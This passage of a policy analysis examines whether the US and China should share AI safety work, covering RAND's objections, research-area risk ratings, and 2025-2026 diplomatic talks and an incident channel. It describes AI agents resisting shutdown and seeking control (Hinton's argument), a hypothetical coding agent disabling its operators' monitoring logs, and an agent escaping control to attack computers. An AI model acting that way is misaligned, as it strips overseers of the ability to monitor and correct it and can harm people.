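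RAND draws the same lesson from the Soviet case and adds Pakistan, where American policymakers saw a reason to withhold the locks. They feared that firmer control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. This is the seatbelt objection applied to a device that doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But RAND says that circumstances tended to favour sharing with both Pakistan and China, and that a lack of earlier contact between experts got in the way.

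The two cases suggest that the effect of sharing safety work depends on whether fear of accidents is holding the recipient back. If it is, a safety device may remove a useful restraint. If the recipient is going ahead regardless, withholding the device only makes accidents more likely. China seems to be going ahead regardless with commercial chatbots, since DeepSeek released its models despite their weak safeguards. Military AI may be different, since a commander has more reason than a software company to worry about a system that fails. The seatbelt objection is therefore much stronger against sharing techniques that would make autonomous weapons dependable than against sharing a better filter for a public chatbot.

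The comparison with nuclear locks also has a technical limit, because only AI safeguards that sit outside the model are as easy to explain without giving away secrets. Knight and Singer would discuss content filters, limits on what an agent may execute, and restrictions on use. They would rule out anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, including the interpretability research that worried RAND.

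### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control, because both help them achieve the goals people give them. Once they are much more intelligent than people, he said, they will be able to talk their operators out of switching them off. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and said that getting rid of AI was not an option.

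Hinton thought this danger gives governments a shared interest that they lack on other AI questions. "All countries want to prevent that," he told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, adding that any country that found a good method would gladly share it. He suggested that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results. This depends on countries being able to share what makes AI safer while refusing to share what makes it more intelligent, a distinction summarised in Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Hinton also met Shanghai's party secretary and a vice minister of science and technology, which gave Chinese officials a chance to hear the argument directly.

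The claim about incentives is persuasive: a government that loses control of its own AI gains nothing from having built it first, and an AI that escaped in China would threaten Americans too. The technical claim is less secure, since a proven method for keeping a very intelligent system obedient would remove the best reason not to build one. Sharing is still right on Hinton's assumptions, because an uncontrolled superintelligence is worse than a strong rival whose AI is under control. Someone who thinks AI takeover is unlikely and Chinese dominance is a real danger would weigh the two risks differently.

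### Whether safety and capability rise together

Even some supporters of cooperation doubt that safety work can be neatly separated from capabilities work. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Donald Trump to seek an AI deal with China but conceded that safety and capabilities are "deeply intertwined". But they argued that the same was true of nuclear technology, and that the superpowers still agreed on arms control and hotlines.

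In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek trailed American models by much more on resisting jailbreaks than on software and cybersecurity tasks. This is partial evidence that safeguards don't improve automatically with capability, and that a company can build a capable model without strong ones.

That is good evidence that safety and capability are not the same thing, but much weaker evidence that a safeguard adds no capability, because it compares models from different companies, which differ in many other ways. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without a given technique and measure the safety and general ability of both versions.

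Whether sharing safety work strengthens a rival also depends on what "safety" means. Refusing to help with a cyberattack is a disposition that a capable model may have or lack. The US standards agency defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", which is close to a definition of a useful product. Safeguards can also reduce usefulness, and Knight and Singer note that current ones often block legitimate requests from people such as biodefence scientists. A filter that could tell these people from attackers would make a model both safer and more useful, so the safety improvements developers most want are often ones that help them commercially. Hinton hopes for a method of stopping AI from wanting control, which sounds more like a change of disposition, but its other effects are unknown because nobody has found it.

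### Sorting research by risk

Bucknall and colleagues took up the problem area by area in April 2025. They began by distinguishing four risks for a country that works with a rival on safety:

- The work advances AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It helps the rival more than it helps the country itself, and so narrows a lead.
- It exposes other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid that researchers need to know about when they model a cyberattack.
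- It gives the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these to four areas of technical research in which countries had begun to cooperate or experts had called for cooperation: verification mechanisms, evaluations, protocols (agreed procedures and standards) and infrastructure, such as shared software and computing power.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
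|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest kind of safety work to share because they mostly record common knowledge. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, without teaching each other how to build anything. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

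Sharing verification work carries less risk of strengthening a rival because verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is different from finding out what data the developer used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance what the cameras could see. It would be harder to limit what AI inspections reveal, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security. A rival that helps design the checking software might also build in a way to cheat, so the paper suggests developing the software openly and paying people to find flaws.

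Evaluations carry more risk because a good test has to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models. A test can also give a rival a score to aim for, and weapons tests involve national security secrets.

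This is a useful answer to the view that all safety cooperation is equally dangerous, but only a partial answer to RAND. The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, two of them from RAND, not measurements of how much capability leaked in practice. The paper mentions that human feedback also improves performance, but it does not rate training techniques or interpretability, which were among RAND's clearest examples. It notes that safety work can make a system more suitable for deployment but does not examine how a rival might then use that system.

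It also leaves out the benefits of sharing. Protocols are safe to share because both sides already know what is in them, but that also limits what a recipient can learn from them. They can still be worthwhile if the obstacle to safety is a lack of agreed procedures, but they will help much less if the obstacle is that nobody knows how to control a very capable model.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

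Sharing safety work requires interest from the other side as well as low risk. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, official standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and technical reports on new models. The researchers read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

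They found strong agreement on two risks: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how AI reaches its results. Agreement was also strong on two approaches to governance: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and officials together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, evaluations, adversarial testing and outside audits, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

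In the moderate cases, the same word can cover different concerns. American documents addressed whether AI would make biological weapons easier to build. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classified this as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them.

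Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state groups. They proposed that talks on technical standards cover reliability and robustness, but only for commercial products. That limit is sensible. The two countries agree most on reliability, but RAND's seatbelt objection also applies most directly to it, so their shared interest does not make the work safe to share.

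The findings are also dated. The team collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked by the time the paper appeared. Meanwhile, Chinese attention to extreme risks has grown. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for dangers including biological misuse and deception, and in September an official Chinese framework warned of AI that replicates itself beyond human control, as Knight and Singer report.

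### One fault, four things to share

Whether sharing safety work would strengthen a rival depends heavily on what is shared, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose an American company finds that its new coding agent sometimes switches off the logs its operators use to monitor it. The company could send a Chinese laboratory an alert, a test for the ability to evade monitoring, a training technique that makes agents more reliable, or a mechanism for proving that a developer has tested the model it released. In the table, the ratings for the test and the mechanism are those Bucknall and colleagues gave to evaluations and verification in general. The other two ratings are illustrative.

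| Item | Recipient gains | Sender gains | What may leak | Risk of strengthening the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | A warning to look for the fault | Fewer accidents with Chinese agents | What the sender's agent can do | Low (illustrative) |
| Evaluation method | A way to measure the danger | A better chance that others catch it before release | Ways to draw out a model's full ability | Minimal/moderate |
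| Training technique | A safer and more dependable agent | Fewer accidents, but a stronger competitor | The technique itself, which may work on other tasks | High (illustrative) |
| Verification mechanism | A way to prove its claims | Evidence that does not depend on trust | Details of chips and security | Minimal |

The alert is the easiest to send because it can describe what the agent did, and under what conditions, without revealing how the company trained it. The Chinese laboratory learns that such a fault is possible and can check for it the same day. But the sender also reveals that its agent can find and disable the logs, and a detailed alert might help an attacker cause the fault deliberately. The action plan released at the Shanghai conference suggests some Chinese interest in such exchanges. It proposed a global framework for "threat information sharing", though Concordia AI found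 no clear means of carrying it out.

Knight and Singer offer a workable rule for the evaluation, which is to share how to run the test but withhold its specific contents. The American company could explain how to set up a realistic but sealed environment, how many times to repeat the trial and how to use a second model as an attacker, but it would withhold the prompts that best bring out the behaviour. The Chinese laboratory would then have to write its own prompts, which might make its test worse. Sheehan would allow more detailed technical exchange where it clearly favours safety, and would discuss methods more broadly if the details proved too risky to share.

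The training technique's safety benefits are largely inseparable from its commercial benefits. An agent that reliably does what its operators intend will leave the logs alone, and it will also finish more of the work they give it. The sender might still share the technique if the fault were dangerous enough and the commercial gain small, as in Sheehan's example, but it would be accepting a stronger rival in return for fewer accidents.

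The verification mechanism adds almost nothing to what an agent can do. It would let the Chinese laboratory show that it had run the agreed test on the model it released, rather than on a more cautious version prepared for inspectors. The American company could use it to prove the same to Beijing. The main difficulty is that much of the technology is immature. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how computing hardware is used are at an early stage, and that methods for mathematically proving that a system meets its specification are inadequate for language models. For now, the two countries could share mainly the research needed to build such mechanisms.

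## Who still backed exchange after the turn, and what governments resumed in 2026

Scientists kept calling for shared safety work throughout 2025, but made a narrower case for it. In April, three months after the release of R1, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. The Ditchley Park statement of 2023 had called for safety advances to be "shared widely", but the *Singapore Consensus* argues that competitors have a common interest in some safety research, as rival aircraft makers do in aviation safety. This is close to Guest and Williams's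 topic-by-topic position.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety met again in Shanghai in July 2025, with Hinton and Yao among the participants. They asked developers to provide safety assurances before deploying powerful models, governments to agree on red lines that others could verify, and funders to invest in systems safe by design. They also wanted a body where national safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their tests.

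Both meetings drew people who already favoured exchange, so they show that a committed group persisted, but not that researchers in general agreed with it. Counts of co-authored papers cover far more people but lag behind opinion because research takes time to publish. The counts Bucknall and colleagues published in April 2025 mostly reflect work begun before R1, so they cannot show whether the change in politics discouraged anyone.

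American polls do not show that the public demanded a harder line. In a July 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of more than 2,000 adults, 53 per cent said the United States should respond to China's growing power with "friendly cooperation and engagement" rather than work to limit that power, up from 40 per cent in 2024. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults that spring, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But neither question mentioned sharing AI safety work with China. Someone could want friendlier relations and strict safety rules and still oppose giving Chinese laboratories anything, so these polls do not show a shift in either direction on sharing itself.

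### Competitors who wanted to cooperate

Several analysts, including Singer and RAND's researchers, supported both competition and narrow exchange. By September 2026 the two leading American AI companies had taken a similar position. ABC News reports in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both say America must protect its lead for national security, but have also called for cooperation with China to manage safety.

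Amodei made this case most explicitly in an essay that month, which called for slowing AI development for safety reasons. He wanted the United States to hold back China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and his essay on DeepSeek had not proposed such cooperation.

Amodei's positions on chip controls and cooperation with China are compatible in principle. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink, so a slowdown lasts only if China joins it or is too far behind to take advantage. Cooperation can help get China to join, and chip controls can help keep it behind. The cooperation he needs is different from sharing safety work. Two countries can agree to slow down without exchanging any research, but each must be able to check that the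 other is complying, which is more demanding than sending an occasional warning.

The slowdown is difficult because China has to agree to it. China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. This is a predictable response to an offer of restraint from someone who also wants to keep China behind. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the slowdown would end as soon as America had a large enough lead.

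But Beijing had not rejected talks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference the same week that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary at that stage. Sacks thought Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI posed risks to both countries.

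### How the official talks resumed

They had begun to do so in the spring. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. In an assessment published ten days later, Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which drew on American and other specialists, was more cautious about the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning official talks on AI. Chinese state media and commentators, who had an obvious interest in this explanation, attributed the plans to American fear of falling behind, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference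 in Shanghai.

The talks started as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for that round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and this exchange ended the gap that followed.

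Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments published afterwards. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said they had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China said it would take place in November.

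The statements also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese statement still calls it AI. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with either government's account of what the other accepted.

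The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and extended their trade truce by two months. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though some experts valued the working groups because the groups could keep problems from escalating. Two days after the statements, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the AI dialogue based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), the spokesperson also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China therefore presented the talks with Washington as an addition to a wider process in which it has more support.

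### Bessent's promise and the Shenzhen summit

In prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent went further than the September statements. He said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, as well as practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

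Bessent's statement is the clearest official American support for safety sharing with China in the period. The Trump administration, which had titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*, was now offering to discuss how to test frontier models. The friendlier Biden administration had ruled out technical collaboration at Geneva. But Bessent described only an expectation, and neither government's September text on the dialogue had mentioned testing.

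Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the account is accurate, this goes well beyond the Lima agreement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. How far beyond is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, which is much narrower. An agreement about major operations might still allow a drone to choose its own target during a small one. The Shenzhen agreement also doesn't require either country to show the other anything, so it belongs with coordination rather than safety sharing.

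The new talks did not ease the competition over technology. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

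In October, China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would leave open the main route for sharing safety research. But a joint project that needed access to an unreleased Chinese model could be harder to arrange.

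Critics at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predicted that Beijing would trade its cooperation for looser technology restrictions, and these events count against part of that prediction. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while the restrictions stayed in place, and Xi still met Trump in the week they became tighter. But the same negotiations covered tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a fragile rapprochement with both trade and AI on the agenda. China may have accepted the AI talks partly to make progress on the other issues, and it had not yet agreed to any major concessions.

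It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as scheduled for that month. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not count as that round, because the September statements promised a separate dialogue on AI.

### Alerts, testing practice and research

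The 2026 announcements involve different kinds of exchange, and governments have gone much further with some than with others.

| Kind of exchange | What governments have promised | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | A continuing dialogue, with another round in November | One discussion during the September trade talks; the November round is unconfirmed |
| Incident alerts | A channel between the two governments | Agreement to set it up; its rules were still unsettled in early October |
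| Testing practice | An exchange that Bessent said the US expected | No confirmed exchange |
| Transfer of unpublished safety research | Nothing in the September statements or Bessent's remarks | No confirmed government transfer |

The incident channel is the firmest promise, because both governments made it in nearly the same words. Yet Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said there had been too little time in September to settle specific questions. They hoped to use the November round to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also wanted to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information,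 and what should happen if a country failed to report one.

Those rules will determine whether the channel carries any safety work. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", a hotline meant mainly to prevent misunderstandings. If an American AI agent escaped its operators' control and began breaking into Chinese computers, American officials could promptly call Beijing to say that this was an accident rather than an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe them, since a government that had ordered an attack could say the same thing. Technical evidence, such as records of the agent's actions, would make the alert more convincing but might also reveal how the system worked.

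A reporting system designed for learning would also include near misses, such as an agent that switched off its monitoring inside a laboratory and did no harm. Developers could learn a good deal from these cases and would have time to act on them. But governments have less reason to report them than to report an accident that is already crossing the border, when silence is dangerous for the country responsible. Staying silent about a fault that never left the laboratory carries little risk, while reporting it exposes a weakness to a rival. Unless the rules require reports of near misses, governments will probably use the channel almost entirely for emergencies.

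Testing practice could fill some of that gap. Bessent's phrase "best practices" suggests procedures, such as when to test a model and who should do it, rather than the questions in a weapons test. Knight and Singer drew much the same distinction. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek suggests that the Americans would have something useful to offer, and China's state-backed laboratories run their own tests, so both countries could contribute.

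American states might also take part in exchanges. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, thought Washington might move slowly and that California could build trust with China first. A state could host researchers or compare safety rules, but it does not control export policy or the federal tests for weapons risks, so it could share little beyond what scientists already exchange at unofficial meetings.

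The *Caixin* article, by Gilad Abiri, pointed out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such an agreement would be close to what the scientists in Shanghai had requested, but it would need the kind of binding rule that Trump opposes. Under the exchange Bessent described, each government could learn how the other tests its models, but neither would have to stop the release of a model that failed.
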